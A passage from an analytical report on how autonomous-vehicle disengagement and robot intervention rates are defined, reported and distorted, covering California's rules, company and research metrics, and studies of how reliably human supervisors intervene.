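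In the cyclist example, the cameras detected her, the computer ran normally and the network produced an output in time, but the output was to pull out into her path. Engineers can often compare what hand-written software did with its specification and call the difference a fault. A trained network has no comparable specification for each situation. It did what its training had led it to do, so on a narrow reading nothing malfunctioned.

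A settled distinction in safety engineering supports the narrow reading. *Functional safety* concerns hazards that arise when a component fails, while *safety of the intended function* concerns hazards that arise when everything works as designed but the design is inadequate for the situation. The new rules list the two separately, along with artificial intelligence safety, among the topics a safety case must address. The department evidently knows that a car can be dangerous without a malfunction, yet it used the word "malfunction" to define the failures that companies report each month. The phrase "on a sustained basis" also fits a lasting fault better than a bad decision that lasts two seconds.

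Other parts of the text suggest a broader reading. The definition of a failure includes, but is not limited to, situations in which the system's driving is "degraded or inhibited". The causes listed for the report include the actions of other road users, weather and construction, which would be odd to list if only broken equipment counted. A company could reasonably decide that a policy's driving was degraded when it pulled out in front of a cyclist, and report the takeover.

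So the answer depends on how companies and the department read the definition, and the text alone does not settle it. Prediction, planning and perception together accounted for about 62 percent of the disengagements with a known cause that Khan and colleagues analysed. Some of these may have involved a malfunction in the ordinary sense, but in many the software was probably working and misjudged the road. If companies adopt the narrow reading, takeovers like these will largely disappear from the public record. The share that disappears may well grow as companies hand more of the driving to trained networks.

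On the employee's morning drive, the old rule counted both the braking for the cyclist and the lost map position. Under the new rule, the lost position is very likely a system failure, but the braking, which was the most dangerous moment of the drive, might not be reported at all. There was no collision, the employee braked rather than the automated system, and immobilization reports apply only to driverless cars. That leaves only the system failure report, which on the narrow reading does not cover the braking either.

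System failure reports still depend on supervisors. A company reports a failure only if the driver took over in response, so a malfunction the driver didn't notice is not counted. In the earlier model's terms, the new measure excludes most precautionary takeovers, as the department wanted. But it may also exclude hazards caused by bad decisions, and it still omits missed hazards. It can also include malfunctions that posed no danger, such as a sensor failure on an empty road.

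Under the new rule, companies must report system failures "irrespective of the results of simulations" that predict how an event would have ended. Once a company accepts that a malfunction led to a takeover, it cannot omit the event because a simulation showed the car stopping in time. The old rule had no such clause, so a company could use a harmless simulation result to argue that safe operation had not required the takeover. The department can also request up to 30 seconds of sensor data from before a failure, along with camera footage. If it does so often, it could learn more from a few dozen events than it did from thousands of one-line descriptions.

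### Stops, hard braking and miles

Immobilization reports cover stopped driverless cars, which takeover counts cannot capture because there is no supervisor on board to take over. For each event, the company must report how long the car was stopped and how people moved it. It must also report whether the car was on rail tracks, blocked an emergency vehicle, or was one of several from the same company that had stopped within 50 metres of each other.

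The measure mostly concerns obstruction, though, and a car that runs a red light does not count as immobilized. Stopping is also often the safest response when the driving system is uncertain. A company that made its cars less likely to stop might report fewer immobilizations while creating more danger.

It is also unclear whether companies must report a stop that ends with help from a *remote assistant*, who gives a driverless car information or a new goal without driving it. If a car blocks a lane for ten minutes and then continues on an assistant's advice, the stop seems to fall outside the definition, because nobody has retrieved or driven the car. But the reporting section lists a command from a remote assistant among the possible ways of moving an immobilized car. Until the department clarifies this, two companies with identical stops could report different numbers.

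Braking events are in some respects the best of the new measures, because they do not depend on anyone's judgement. Onboard computers can detect them automatically, and the thresholds are the same for every company and supervisor. A deceleration of 5 metres per second squared is about half the acceleration of gravity, and a car braking at exactly that rate loses 3 metres per second, or about 7 mph, in 0.6 seconds. The measure also applies with or without a driver, so it could allow some comparison of a policy before and after the supervisor leaves the car.

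Hard braking can be good driving, as when a car stops for a child, or bad driving, as when it stops for a shadow and risks a crash behind it. The report helps separate these cases because the company must state how the system classified the object it braked for, with "no recognized object" as an option, and give the distance and closing speed. The department dropped an earlier proposal that companies describe the causes of each event and what they had done about them, because people would have had to review each case by hand.

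Restricting the reports to roads of 35 mph or more is a larger loss, because it leaves out slower city streets, where cars meet many of their pedestrians and cyclists. The department chose this restriction because unexpected braking is more likely to lead to a collision at higher speeds, and because it did not want harmless manoeuvres to mislead the public. The report also cannot capture cases where a policy should have braked but did not.

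The monthly mileage figures let analysts convert these counts into rates. They separate driverless miles from miles with a driver, which avoids the mixed totals that make some companies' own announcements hard to use. They do not break down miles by road or weather. Companies must give coordinates for each failure, stop and braking event, but not for the driving in between, so an analyst can map the events but cannot tell how much driving took place in each location.

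### A break in the record

The new duties begin 120 days after the regulations take effect, which is 26 August 2026 if that period runs from 28 April. Companies must file by the first business day on or after the fifteenth of the following month, so reports for September, the first full month, are due on 15 October. In early October 2026, reports for a full month were not yet due, and there was too little data to judge the new measures. Neither the old disengagement section nor the new sections on failures, immobilizations and mileage require the department to publish the reports, so public access depends on what the department does with them.

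The last full reporting year under the old rule ended on 30 November 2025. The next yearly report would have been due on 1 January 2027, but the repeal removed that requirement. Companies therefore owe neither a yearly disengagement report nor monthly system failure reports for the almost nine months between December 2025 and late August 2026. A company that applies for driverless testing must still disclose its system failures from the year before its application, which will fill part of the gap for some fleets.

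Joining the two series would be misleading, because the published rate can fall even if the driving stays the same. Suppose neither the car nor the driver in the baseline programme changes, and one of its 10 hazards per 10,000 miles comes from a malfunction while the other nine come from bad decisions. If the company reported every takeover under the old rule and follows the narrow reading of the new one, its published rate will fall from 14.5 to about 1 per 10,000 miles.

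## How companies and research papers count interventions differently

California's old and new rules can give very different disengagement rates for the same drive, and companies and researchers have added many definitions of their own. Some count takeovers, while others measure how long a human is in control. They may divide the result by distance, hours, trips or the steps of a robot's control loop.

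### One hour of driving, five figures

Suppose a test car makes 20 short trips in an hour at a steady 30 km/h. The supervisor takes over 6 times, for 90 seconds in all, and the takeovers fall within 4 of the 20 trips. Her company could truthfully publish any of these figures:

- 6 interventions per hour
- 5 km per intervention
- 2.5 percent of the time under human control
- 80 percent of trips without an intervention
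- 99 percent "autonomy"

The last figure uses a formula that *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues at the chipmaker NVIDIA, 2016) introduced for a network that steers a car from camera images. For *N* interventions in *T* seconds, autonomy is (1 − 6*N*/*T*) × 100. The formula assumes that every intervention takes 6 seconds, so the 6 takeovers count as 36 seconds, or 1 percent of the hour. They actually lasted 15 seconds each on average, so the car drove itself for 97.5 percent of the time.

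This hour can be described as 99 percent autonomy or as one intervention every ten minutes, and a reader would probably think better of the car given the first description. The figures can also move in opposite directions. The table compares the original hour with two other invented hours, each with 20 trips at the same speed.

| Hour | Takeovers | Km per intervention | Time under human control | Trips without an intervention | "Autonomy" |
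|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6, lasting 90 s, in 4 trips | 5 | 2.5% | 80% | 99% |
| Long takeovers | 3, lasting 300 s, in 3 trips | 10 | 8.3% | 85% | 99.5% |
| Brief, clustered takeovers | 12, lasting 60 s, in 2 trips | 2.5 | 1.7% | 90% | 98% |

In the hour with long takeovers, the supervisor might have driven through roadworks that the policy could not handle. Every measure improves except the share of time under human control, which more than triples. In the hour with brief takeovers, the car might have hesitated repeatedly at one awkward junction. The number of takeovers doubles, but the supervisor drives for less time and more trips finish without her help. A company that chose its measure after seeing the log could report progress for either hour.

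Speed and trip length also affect the figures. If a car moves from roads where it averages 30 km/h to roads where it averages 60, the distance per intervention rises from 5 to 10 km, even if the supervisor still takes over 6 times an hour. If the company combined the original 20 trips into 10 pairs and counted each pair as one trip, the share of trips without an intervention would be between 60 and 80 percent, depending on which trips it paired.

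### The several meanings of "autonomy"

Bojarski and colleagues applied their formula only in a simulator, which played back video recorded by a human driver and shifted each image to approximate what the camera would have seen if the network had been steering. When the virtual car was more than a metre from the lane centre, the simulator counted an intervention and put the car back. The researchers assumed that a person would need six seconds to take control, re-centre the car and restart the self-steering.

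Because every intervention has the same fixed length, this kind of autonomy is an intervention rate in another form. At 98 percent, the car needs one intervention every 5 minutes. At 99 percent it needs one every 10 minutes, and at 99.9 percent one every 100 minutes. The increase from 99 to 99.9 percent is therefore a tenfold improvement, even though the percentage changes by less than one point.

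The simulated version has an advantage over most company figures because it counts interventions by a fixed rule, so a driver's nervousness doesn't affect the total. Two networks tested on the same recordings can be compared fairly, at least on keeping to a lane. The network only steered, so its score doesn't measure braking or giving way.

For the road test, Bojarski and colleagues instead measured the fraction of time the car steered itself, excluding lane changes and turns from one road to another. This was about 98 percent on a typical drive from their office in Holmdel, New Jersey, to Atlantic Highlands. They also drove 10 miles on a motorway without an intervention.

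*A Survey of Deep Learning Techniques for Autonomous Driving* (2019) reports "an autonomy of 98%" on a 20 km drive directly after the simulator formula. The road figure does not establish how often the driver took over, though a reader would naturally combine it with the formula and infer a takeover every 5 minutes. If the drive took 25 minutes, 2 percent of it was 30 seconds, which could have been five takeovers of 6 seconds or one of 30. The lane changes and turns would add to either count.

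Later projects kept the formula but changed its inputs. *A Convolutional Neural Network Approach Towards Self-Driving Cars* (2019) used 5 seconds per intervention, the average its researchers observed in a simulator, and reported 86.43 percent autonomy. With NVIDIA's 6 seconds, the same run would score 83.7 percent. Either way, the car needed help about every 37 seconds, which is easier to understand than the percentage.

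*AutoDRIVE* (2022), a technical report on a platform for autonomous driving research, returned to the 6-second figure but described it as the standard time for an unaware person to intervene. NVIDIA's figure had covered the whole intervention, including re-centring the car and restarting the system. AutoDRIVE's simulated car scored 100 percent by completing several laps at full throttle without leaving the drivable area. A car could weave across the track and still pass that test, whereas NVIDIA's simulator would have counted an intervention once the car was one metre from the centre.

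### Apple's "important" disengagements

Apple is the most extreme example of a company changing its figures by changing its definition. From July 2018 it disclosed only what it called important disengagements. According to AppleInsider's *Apple's self-driving vehicles disengage frequently by design, reveals letter to DMV*, these occurred in situations that might have led to a safety-related event or a breach of traffic rules. Apple told the department that its earlier disclosures had been "over-inclusive".

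MacRumors' *Apple's Self-Driving Car Performance May Not Be So Bad After All* (2019) worked out the effect of counting only important disengagements. Apple's cars had driven 56,135 miles since July with 28 important disengagements, or one every 2,005 miles. On the full data, the figure was one every 1.1 miles, a rate about 1,800 times higher. The cars may have improved somewhat in the meantime, but the new definition must account for nearly all of the difference.

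The choice of definition also changed how Apple compared with its competitors. Automotive Fleet reported 2018 averages of 0.09 disengagements per 1,000 miles for Waymo, the lowest of any company, and 871.65 for Apple, the highest. Apple's rate was nearly 10,000 times Waymo's. Apple's important disengagements come to about 0.5 per 1,000 miles, only five or six times Waymo's rate. Neither ratio is a sound comparison of the cars, because Waymo may have used a threshold different from both of Apple's.

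Even Apple's 871.65 is hard to interpret. If it averages the whole reporting period, and Apple counted almost every disengagement at first but only the few important ones after June, then the rate in the earlier months would have been higher than 871.65.

The new definition was arguably better because, in terms of the earlier model, it removed most precautionary interventions and kept takeovers that were more likely to have prevented harm. But it relied on Apple's judgement of what might have happened, and Apple described its method in an attachment that AppleInsider says was unpublished. It also didn't isolate failures of the policy. Two of the 28 events were minor collisions that, according to MacRumors, were not the fault of Apple's vehicles. If Apple had kept applying the new count in the same way, outsiders could reasonably have used it to follow Apple's progress from July 2018 onward,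 but not to compare Apple with other companies.

The California DMV cautioned that the reports were not meant for comparing companies or drawing broad conclusions about their technology. The Robot Report, covering the same year's figures from 48 companies, noted complaints that the state's definition was vague enough to let companies leave events out. Others wanted to weight the data by the difficulty of the driving. Weighting would help account for differences in driving conditions, but it can't correct for one company reporting nearly every disengagement while another reports only those it considers important.

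### What a company can record inside the car

A company's internal records can be much more detailed than the totals it publishes. Mehta, Chkhaidze and Wang (2020), in *Developing IncidentUIdroid*, describe a tablet application that they built as students working with NVIDIA. NVIDIA's test cars carried a pilot, who drove when necessary, and a co-pilot, who logged what happened. For each disengagement, the application showed a survey about the cause, the car's position and how uncomfortable the forward and sideways motion had been. One possible cause was the end of the drive, so analysts could separate routine disengagements from safety problems.

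The co-pilot could also press a button to record an "event", when the car did something uncomfortable or otherwise notable but the pilot did not take over. These records are useful because a second person may notice some of the hazards that the pilot lets pass. An analyst would still have to sort the events before using them, since Mehta and colleagues' examples range from ride discomfort and engine failure to an animal crossing the road.

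The logging procedure could change the rate. After a disengagement, the car would not return to autonomous mode until someone had submitted the survey, which gave pilots a small reason to tolerate a rough manoeuvre rather than take over. Mehta and colleagues do not report such an effect, but two companies with different paperwork could plausibly get different counts from similar cars and pilots.

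California's disengagement reports did not include takeovers by customers using driver-assistance systems they had to supervise, such as Tesla's. If owners pool their own logs instead, each decides what to count, which drives to record and how early to step in. Some will take over because the car chose a slow lane. The pooled logs could reveal a large change between software versions if the same owners drove the same routes throughout, but they would be a poor basis for comparing Tesla with a company whose trained drivers follow written instructions.

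### Remote assistance as an uncounted intervention

A company can also reduce its takeovers by having a remote assistant help the car. Suppose a delivery van blocks the lane. In a supervised test car, the driver takes the wheel and steers around it, which is an intervention under almost any definition. A driverless car might stop and request help. An assistant looks at the camera images and approves a path around the van, which the car then drives itself. A human has again made the decision that the policy could not, but autonomous mode never ended and nobody took control.

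California's old rule covered a remote operator who ended autonomous mode, but not advice that left it running.

Remote assistance could greatly reduce the takeover rate. Suppose that 4 of the 6 takeovers in the example hour happened because something blocked the lane, and that a remote assistant could have resolved all 4. If the company introduces remote assistance and changes nothing else, its rate falls from 6 takeovers an hour to 2, but the car still needs a human 6 times. A fair comparison would have to count both takeovers and requests for help, and report them separately to show the shift from one to the other.

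A remote assistant can't do everything a safety driver does, though. An assistant has time to study a blocked lane because the car has already stopped, but can't be expected to notice a cyclist and brake within a second. The 2 remaining takeovers in the example are therefore likely to be the more urgent ones, and the average takeover becomes more serious as the count falls. Using assistance makes sense because it frees supervisors for the work only they can do, but it also means the new rate can't be compared with the old one.

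Remote assistance also tends to change who decides that the car needs help. A safety driver can take over when the policy makes a mistake with high confidence. If assistance begins only when the car requests it, the number of requests depends on how well the policy detects its own difficulties, and a car that pulls out in front of a cyclist without registering uncertainty generates no request.

### Research in which the human decides

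Robotics researchers distinguish *human-gated* methods, in which a person watches the policy and steps in at will, from *robot-gated* methods, in which the policy, or a program attached to it, signals for help. They usually use both to collect training data, so in these papers the intervention rate mainly measures how much human work the training takes.

In *RLIF*, Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) present a human-gated method that trains a policy from the supervisor's decisions to intervene. They define the intervention rate as the fraction of steps under intervention, so a single long takeover can raise the rate more than many short ones. A step is one cycle of the control loop, which ran ten times per second on their robot arm.

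Their simulated experts show how much this measure can differ from a count of takeovers. In the setting labelled as a 30 percent intervention rate, the expert starts a takeover at a random point within the next 10 steps and keeps control for 1 to 5 steps. In the setting labelled 85 percent, the expert starts within 2 steps and keeps control for 12 to 16. Averaging these ranges gives a new takeover about every 8 or 9 steps in the 30 percent setting and every 15 or 16 in the 85 percent setting, so the setting with the higher intervention rate has roughly half as many takeovers.

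Other simulated experts in the same paper decide whether to intervene by comparing, at each step, the estimated value of their own action with that of the policy's action. If the expert's action is better by a set margin, the expert intervenes with a high probability, such as 0.95. Otherwise it intervenes with the remaining probability, 0.05. The researchers therefore choose both the detection rate and the frequency of precautionary interventions, which road testers struggle to measure. Even a flawless policy would face a needless intervention in about one step out of 20. At ten steps per second, that is one every two seconds, far more often than any real supervisor would tolerate.

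Luo and colleagues also tested their method with a real person, who supervised a robot arm as it fitted a peg into a hole and unfolded a cloth. The person took over by touching a 3D mouse and returned control by letting go. Each attempt lasted at most 5 seconds, so a one-second takeover would cover at least 20 percent of its steps. A driving company would count the same takeover as one intervention and give little weight to its length.

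The effort of taking over has an explicit place in the work of Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, who model when a human will intervene. In simplified form, their model for a given situation is:

probability of intervening = Φ(*V*<sub>human</sub> − *V*<sub>robot</sub> − *k*)

Here *V*<sub>human</sub> is the value of what the human would do, *V*<sub>robot</sub> is the value of what the human expects the robot to do, and *k* is the effort of intervening. Φ, the cumulative distribution function of the normal distribution, turns the result into a probability, so a result of zero means a 50 percent chance of intervening. People are more likely to step in when a robot's hand moves quickly toward a glass jar than toward a plastic one, because the expected loss is greater.

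If the human expects the robot to do as well as she would, the two values cancel and only the effort of intervening, *k*, matters. She intervenes 16 percent of the time when *k* is 1 and 2.3 percent when *k* is 2. A clumsier controller, or a form to fill in after each takeover, could therefore cut the rate to about a seventh with the same policy and the same person. The model also implies that a robot's reputation affects its intervention rate, because *V*<sub>robot</sub> depends on what the human believes about the robot. A supervisor who saw an early version fail may keep intervening after the engineers have fixed the fault.

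Korkmaz and Bıyık used the effort term to keep their simulated humans' intervention ratio below 30 percent. Ten people then supervised a real robot arm whose task was to put an octagonal block through a matching hole. They could take over at any time with a game controller, and their intervention rate was around 30 to 40 percent. The paper doesn't state the denominator, but the figure is probably a share of time steps, since Korkmaz and Bıyık use it to explain a baseline that always predicts "no intervention". If so, the real people were in control somewhat more than the simulated ones. The tasks, policies and controls all differed, so the higher rate doesn't mean that the real robot was more dangerous.

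### Research in which the robot asks

*Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) describes AIM, a robot-gated method that starts with two runs in which an expert intervenes at will. A second network learns from these runs to score how likely the expert is to object to the policy's next action. When the score passes a threshold, the policy hands control to the expert, who keeps it until the policy's proposed actions are close enough to the expert's own.

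Cai and colleagues define the overall intervention rate as the expert's share of all collected data. They also report *expert-involved steps*, the number of steps that require the expert's attention. The two measures can lead to different conclusions. In a driving simulator, the human-gated method PVP had an intervention rate of 19 percent, compared with 24 percent for AIM. But PVP's expert had to watch all 2,000 steps to intervene in about 400. AIM's expert drove for about 1,900 of 7,700 steps and, after the two opening runs, could ignore the rest.

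So PVP required less driving from the expert, both in total and as a share, while AIM required attention for a much smaller part of the robot's operation. Someone who supervises one robot full time may prefer fewer takeovers, but a person responsible for ten robots cannot watch them all and needs them to ask for help. The expert in these experiments was a trained neural network, and Cai and colleagues ran no tests with real people, so the step counts are a proxy for human attention and don't measure how tiring or reliable it would be.

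AIM's request rate also depends on its threshold, which the system updates during training. The threshold is the score that the top 5 percent of the policy's own past situations exceed. A researcher who chose 10 percent instead would presumably see more requests from an equally good policy. Cai and colleagues find that AIM makes fewer requests as training proceeds, so the percentage alone does not determine the rate. Comparing AIM's rate with another robot's would still require knowing both thresholds.

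When a human decides whether to intervene, as in road testing, a low intervention rate may reflect the supervisor as much as the policy. If the robot itself requests help, a low rate can mean that the policy is good or that it doesn't detect its own mistakes, and there may be nobody watching to catch them.

### Which comparisons the definitions allow

The table shows what each group of researchers measured. Its last column gives the comparison each measure best supports, assuming exposure stays the same.

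| Source | Numerator | Denominator | Who decides on a takeover | Human | Supported comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bojarski and colleagues, simulator | Departures of more than 1 m from the lane centre, at 6 seconds each | Elapsed time | A fixed rule | Simulated | Lane keeping by two networks on the same recordings |
| Bojarski and colleagues, road | Time the car steers itself | Driving time without lane changes or turns | The driver | Real | Lane keeping on the same route with the same driver |
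| Luo and colleagues | Steps under intervention | All steps | The human or simulated expert | Simulated in benchmarks, real on the robot arm | Human control needed under the same intervention strategy |
| Korkmaz and Bıyık | Probably steps under intervention | Probably all steps | The human, at any step | Both, in separate experiments | Human control needed with the same controls and similar people |
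| Cai and colleagues | Steps driven by the expert | All steps | The expert for two runs, then the robot | Simulated | Expert control needed with the same request threshold |

Converting the share of steps under expert control into takeovers per hour requires the average length of a takeover. Even then, a training rate and a road-testing rate measure different things, because during training the policy changes from one run to the next and the expert may intervene only to teach it. Cai and colleagues therefore evaluate the finished policy in 50 separate runs without an expert. Companies usually can't run such a test, because their supervisors take over mainly to keep people safe.

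### A proposal for a common measure

Paz, Lai and colleagues (2020) at the University of California, San Diego, tried to make road-test figures comparable by recording more about each takeover. Their paper, *Autonomous Vehicle Benchmarking using Unbiased Metrics*, proposes the mean distance and mean time between interventions, calculated separately for autonomous driving and for the manual driving that follows a takeover. The autonomous figures show how far the car gets by itself, and the manual figures show how much the human has to drive each time. A device in the car records when autonomous mode starts and ends, so the researchers can measure each takeover's length instead of assuming it is 6 seconds.

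Paz and colleagues tried this on a small electric vehicle that delivered mail on campus in the summer and autumn of 2019. It covered 89.9 km in 6.9 hours of autonomous driving, and one safety driver made all the interventions.

| Period | Autonomous distance per intervention | Autonomous time per intervention | Manual distance per intervention | Manual time per intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
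| Summer | 414 m | 114 s | 24 m | 13 s |
| Autumn | 283 m | 84 s | 19 m | 12 s |
| Both | 380 m | 106 s | 23 m | 12 s |

These four averages are enough to calculate most of the other measures. The vehicle needed about 34 interventions per hour of autonomous driving, or roughly 235 in all. The human drove for about 10 percent of the time but only 6 percent of the distance, because manual driving was slower. NVIDIA's formula would give 95 percent autonomy, but the vehicle drove itself for just under 90 percent of the time. The formula counts only about half of the human's driving time, because the real takeovers lasted about twice as long as the time it assigns to each one.

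Interventions per kilometre rose by nearly half between summer and autumn, which Paz and colleagues attribute to heavier traffic and to students moving in and starting classes. The driver was the same throughout, so a change of staff can't explain the rise, but a change in that driver's caution could.

To account for exposure more generally, Paz and colleagues propose dividing roads into four types: freeways, regular roads, private test roads and "dynamic" roads, which have no marked lanes and include alleys and pedestrian walkways. The two delivery routes were of similar length, but dynamic roads made up about 22 percent of one and 58 percent of the other, so a single average over both would depend on how much of the driving was on each route. Under the proposal, companies would compare cars only on the same type of road, which requires mileage by road type that California's reports lacked.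 Paz and colleagues also complain that most of the state's reports were not adjusted for distance or time. This is too harsh about distance, since companies had to list their autonomous miles.

They also mapped where interventions happened, which can reveal local causes that an average rate hides. Many interventions were near junctions, construction sites and busy walkways. At one walkway, metal posts left the vehicle about 11 cm of clearance on each side, and the driver quite often had to take over to get through. Moving the posts apart would have improved the vehicle's intervention rate without any change to its software.

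The maps are less suitable for comparing vehicles. The procedure divides the count in each square by the highest count on the map, so the worst square always scores 1, whether it had 2 interventions or 200. It also doesn't adjust for how many times the vehicle passed through each square, so a route the vehicle drives often can look worse than a more dangerous one. Both problems would be easy to fix with data the vehicle already recorded.

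The word "unbiased" in the paper's title is partly an overstatement. Better logs remove the guesswork about distance, duration and place, but they do not show whether an intervention was necessary or which hazards the driver missed. A common measure would also need a record of supervisors' instructions and a test of how reliably supervisors follow them.

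## How reliably human supervisors intervene

Missed hazards and needless takeovers both distort an intervention rate. Researchers have measured both errors, mostly with small groups in artificial settings. They found that supervisors can miss hazards they are looking straight at, and that people often step in because a machine is stuck rather than about to do harm.

### Watching the obstacle and hitting it

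*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) tested 106 drivers in three test-track experiments. The drivers supervised highly reliable automation for 30 minutes before the car in front changed lanes and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag. Across two of the experiments, 21 of 76 drivers (28 percent) hit the object while looking at it.

Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, re-examined the recordings of those 76 drivers to see what each one did and when. A safety driver in the back seat simulated the automation, keeping the car behind the lead vehicle at up to 70 km/h. Drivers could first see the obstacle from the top of a rise, about 11 seconds before they would reach it. The lead vehicle then hid the obstacle until the test car was about 3 seconds, or 60 metres, from it. The test car did not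 brake or give a warning. The researchers had told all the drivers to supervise continuously, to intervene when needed, and that the car might not handle objects in the lane. In the larger experiment, they taught this in a classroom.

All 55 drivers who avoided the obstacle steered around it. Of the 21 who crashed, none braked, but about half began to steer before the impact. So roughly 66 of the 76 drivers (87 percent) intervened, but only 55 (72 percent) avoided the crash. The model used earlier counts every detected hazard as averted, so it would have counted about 11 of the 21 crashes as avoided. A log that records only whether the supervisor took over cannot distinguish an intervention that prevented a crash from one that came too late.

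Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel did not reduce crashes. Nine of the 30 drivers with this requirement crashed, compared with 12 of the 46 without it. Reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road, and nearly everyone was looking ahead for the last two seconds. Most of the drivers who crashed seem to have been waiting for the car to act, since 95 percent of them said afterwards that they had expected it to.

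These figures do not give a general detection rate, because the hazard was deliberately difficult and each driver met it only once. With 76 drivers, the true crash share for this scenario could plausibly be anywhere from 19 to 39 percent. Trained safety drivers on a public road might do better because they expect trouble, or worse because they have watched the same car for months. Still, the result shows that supervisors who are looking at the road and understand their job do not reliably catch an obvious hazard.

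The test-track study also casts doubt on the common practice of treating a lack of intervention as approval. Korkmaz and Bıyık train robots partly on the moments when nobody intervenes, reasoning that a person who chose not to step in found the robot's actions good enough. About ten of the test-track drivers neither steered nor braked before they crashed. By that reasoning, their inaction would count as approval, and a policy trained on it could learn the mistakes that supervisors fail to correct.

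### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, after its supervisor, unlike the drivers on the test track, had failed to watch the road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). According to the report, the car, a modified Volvo SUV, was driving itself when it struck a 49-year-old woman crossing the road outside a crosswalk. The road was dry and had street lighting, according to the NTSB's summary.

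The operator had been in charge of the car for about 19 minutes. The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was her failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was looking at her phone during the trip. It also criticized Uber for overseeing its operators poorly and doing too little about their complacency.

Nineteen minutes is less than the half hour that drivers spent on the test track, so a supervisor can stop watching even without a long, dull shift. The crash also shows that an intervention count can reveal little about a supervisor like this. The whole drive could add at most one takeover to Uber's total. If the car had made a mistake earlier in the trip that caused no harm, the operator would probably have missed that too, and Uber would have recorded uneventful miles.

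A camera that tracks the operator's gaze could have detected that the operator in Tempe was looking away from the road. It would have detected very little in the final seconds on the test track, because the drivers were already looking at the obstacle. A company therefore has to check that its supervisors watch the road and, separately, that they act on what they see.

### Long waits and growing trust

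Supervising a policy gets harder as the policy improves and hazards become rarer. Staying ready for a rare event is tiring, and people get worse at it the longer nothing happens, an effect psychologists call loss of vigilance. In the earlier baseline programme, with 10 hazards per 10,000 miles, a supervisor averaging 25 mph meets a hazard about once every 40 hours, or once in a working week. If engineers cut hazards to 1 per 10,000 miles, she meets one about every ten weeks and may still have only two or three seconds to respond.

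Victor and colleagues call this decline an "irony of automation", but their experiments do not show it directly because they did not vary how reliable the car was. Pipkorn and colleagues cite a more direct comparison between adaptive cruise control, which normally brakes for the car ahead, and ordinary cruise control, which does not. When the adaptive system failed without warning, its users braked later than drivers using the ordinary one in the same situation.

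After the conflict in the test-track experiments, each driver rated how much they had trusted the car to handle it. All 21 drivers who crashed were among the 46 who reported high trust. Another 26 reported low trust, and the typical driver in that group began steering 1.9 seconds before reaching the obstacle, compared with 1.1 seconds for the typical high-trust driver. At 70 km/h, those times correspond to distances of about 37 and 21 metres.

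Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that high-trust drivers let the obstacle loom larger before acting because they were waiting for the car to brake. This is plausible, but the drivers rated their trust after the event, when those who had just hit a balloon car had an obvious reason to say they trusted the automation. The researchers also found, from evidence that does not depend on hindsight, that about 70 percent of those who crashed had paid little visual attention to the road ahead during the preceding half hour.

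People also lose some of their early, cautious responses when they supervise a car instead of driving it. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator study, compared ordinary driving with automation that steers and controls speed under constant supervision. Under automation, drivers made their first relevant manoeuvre later and had less time left before a collision. Most of them responded proactively when driving manually. When a pedestrian nears the kerb, a driver can ease off the accelerator without anyone noticing. A supervisor who does the same may have to end autonomous mode, and if the pedestrian then stays on the pavement, the log records a precautionary takeover. Her company's dislike of such takeovers could discourage the caution that makes human drivers safer.

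Reaction times from California's early reports are weak evidence of how reliably supervisors intervene. Song, Chitturi and Noyce (2021), in *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences*, reviewed studies that put test drivers' average reaction time at 0.83 to 0.87 seconds. But California measured reaction time from the moment the car alerted the driver to a failure, so no reaction time is recorded if the car pulls out in front of a cyclist without an alert. Researchers in some of these studies also expected reaction times to lengthen as drivers came to trust the cars.

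### What prompts people to take over

Human supervisors also intervene when there is no danger, and researchers have begun to study why. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot arm while it learned three tasks, over 24 training runs and about 200,000 time steps in total. For each task, the researchers also trained a reference policy and a value function, which estimates how soon the reference policy could finish the task from any given position. The function's value therefore rises as the robot gets closer to success.

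People tended to take over after the value, which tracked the robot's progress, had levelled off or fallen for a while. The robot's moves scored about the same just when people took over as at other times, so people were responding to a lack of recent progress rather than to a bad move.

The researchers tested this idea on held-out data. A rule that predicted an intervention whenever recent progress was low caught 61 percent of the real interventions, compared with 45 percent for a rule based on the quality of the robot's current move. But only 17.5 percent of the interventions predicted by the better rule happened, so people usually did not intervene when progress was low. Lack of progress was the best explanation the researchers tried, but it leaves much of people's behaviour unexplained.

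Many laboratory studies use simulated supervisors. Those in *RLIF*, by Luo and colleagues, compare the robot's current action with their own to decide when to intervene. Teegavarapu and colleagues ranked six training methods by how well each worked with four real supervisors. A simulated supervisor that responded to stalled progress produced the same ranking, but one that responded to bad moves did not. A researcher who models the supervisor wrongly may therefore choose the wrong training method.

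Participants in the study intervened when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress. If the instructions gave them this criterion, the finding is partly a result of the instructions. The simulated arm also could not hurt anyone, so the experiment does not show what people do when a robot is both stuck and close to someone's hand.

With those limits, the finding is a good reason not to treat interventions as signs of danger. A car that waits behind a delivery van for two minutes is probably quite safe, while one that approaches a red light at full speed is dangerous even though it is making progress. A supervisor who responds mainly to stalls will take over from the first car and may be late to take over from the second. In the earlier model, this raises *f* without raising *s*. A company that compared a hesitant policy with a bold one could easily conclude from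 the takeovers that the bold one was safer.

The corrections were also of mixed quality. The human's action scored higher than the robot's in 51.8 to 69.9 percent of corrections, depending on the participant. The score may underrate some corrections because it comes from a reference policy with its own way of doing the task. For example, someone who prefers to grasp an object from the other side may lose points for a sensible plan.

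A supervisor may be right to take over because of a real problem and then correct it badly. An analyst should therefore assess the decision to take over separately from the correction. A training method that copies every correction as though an expert had made it will copy many bad ones.

Some disengagements happen without the supervisor deciding to intervene. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, based on interviews with people who use driver-assistance systems, describes drivers who switched the system off by accident. One had trouble turning the wheel enough for Tesla's Autopilot to detect his or her hands without disengaging it, so a check meant to keep the driver attentive was adding false takeovers. In other cases the system disengaged itself because the driver had ignored its prompts, which means an inattentive supervisor can raise the disengagement count. These drivers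 were customers rather than trained testers, but any car that disengages when someone turns the wheel can be disengaged by accident.

### Experienced users of a coding agent

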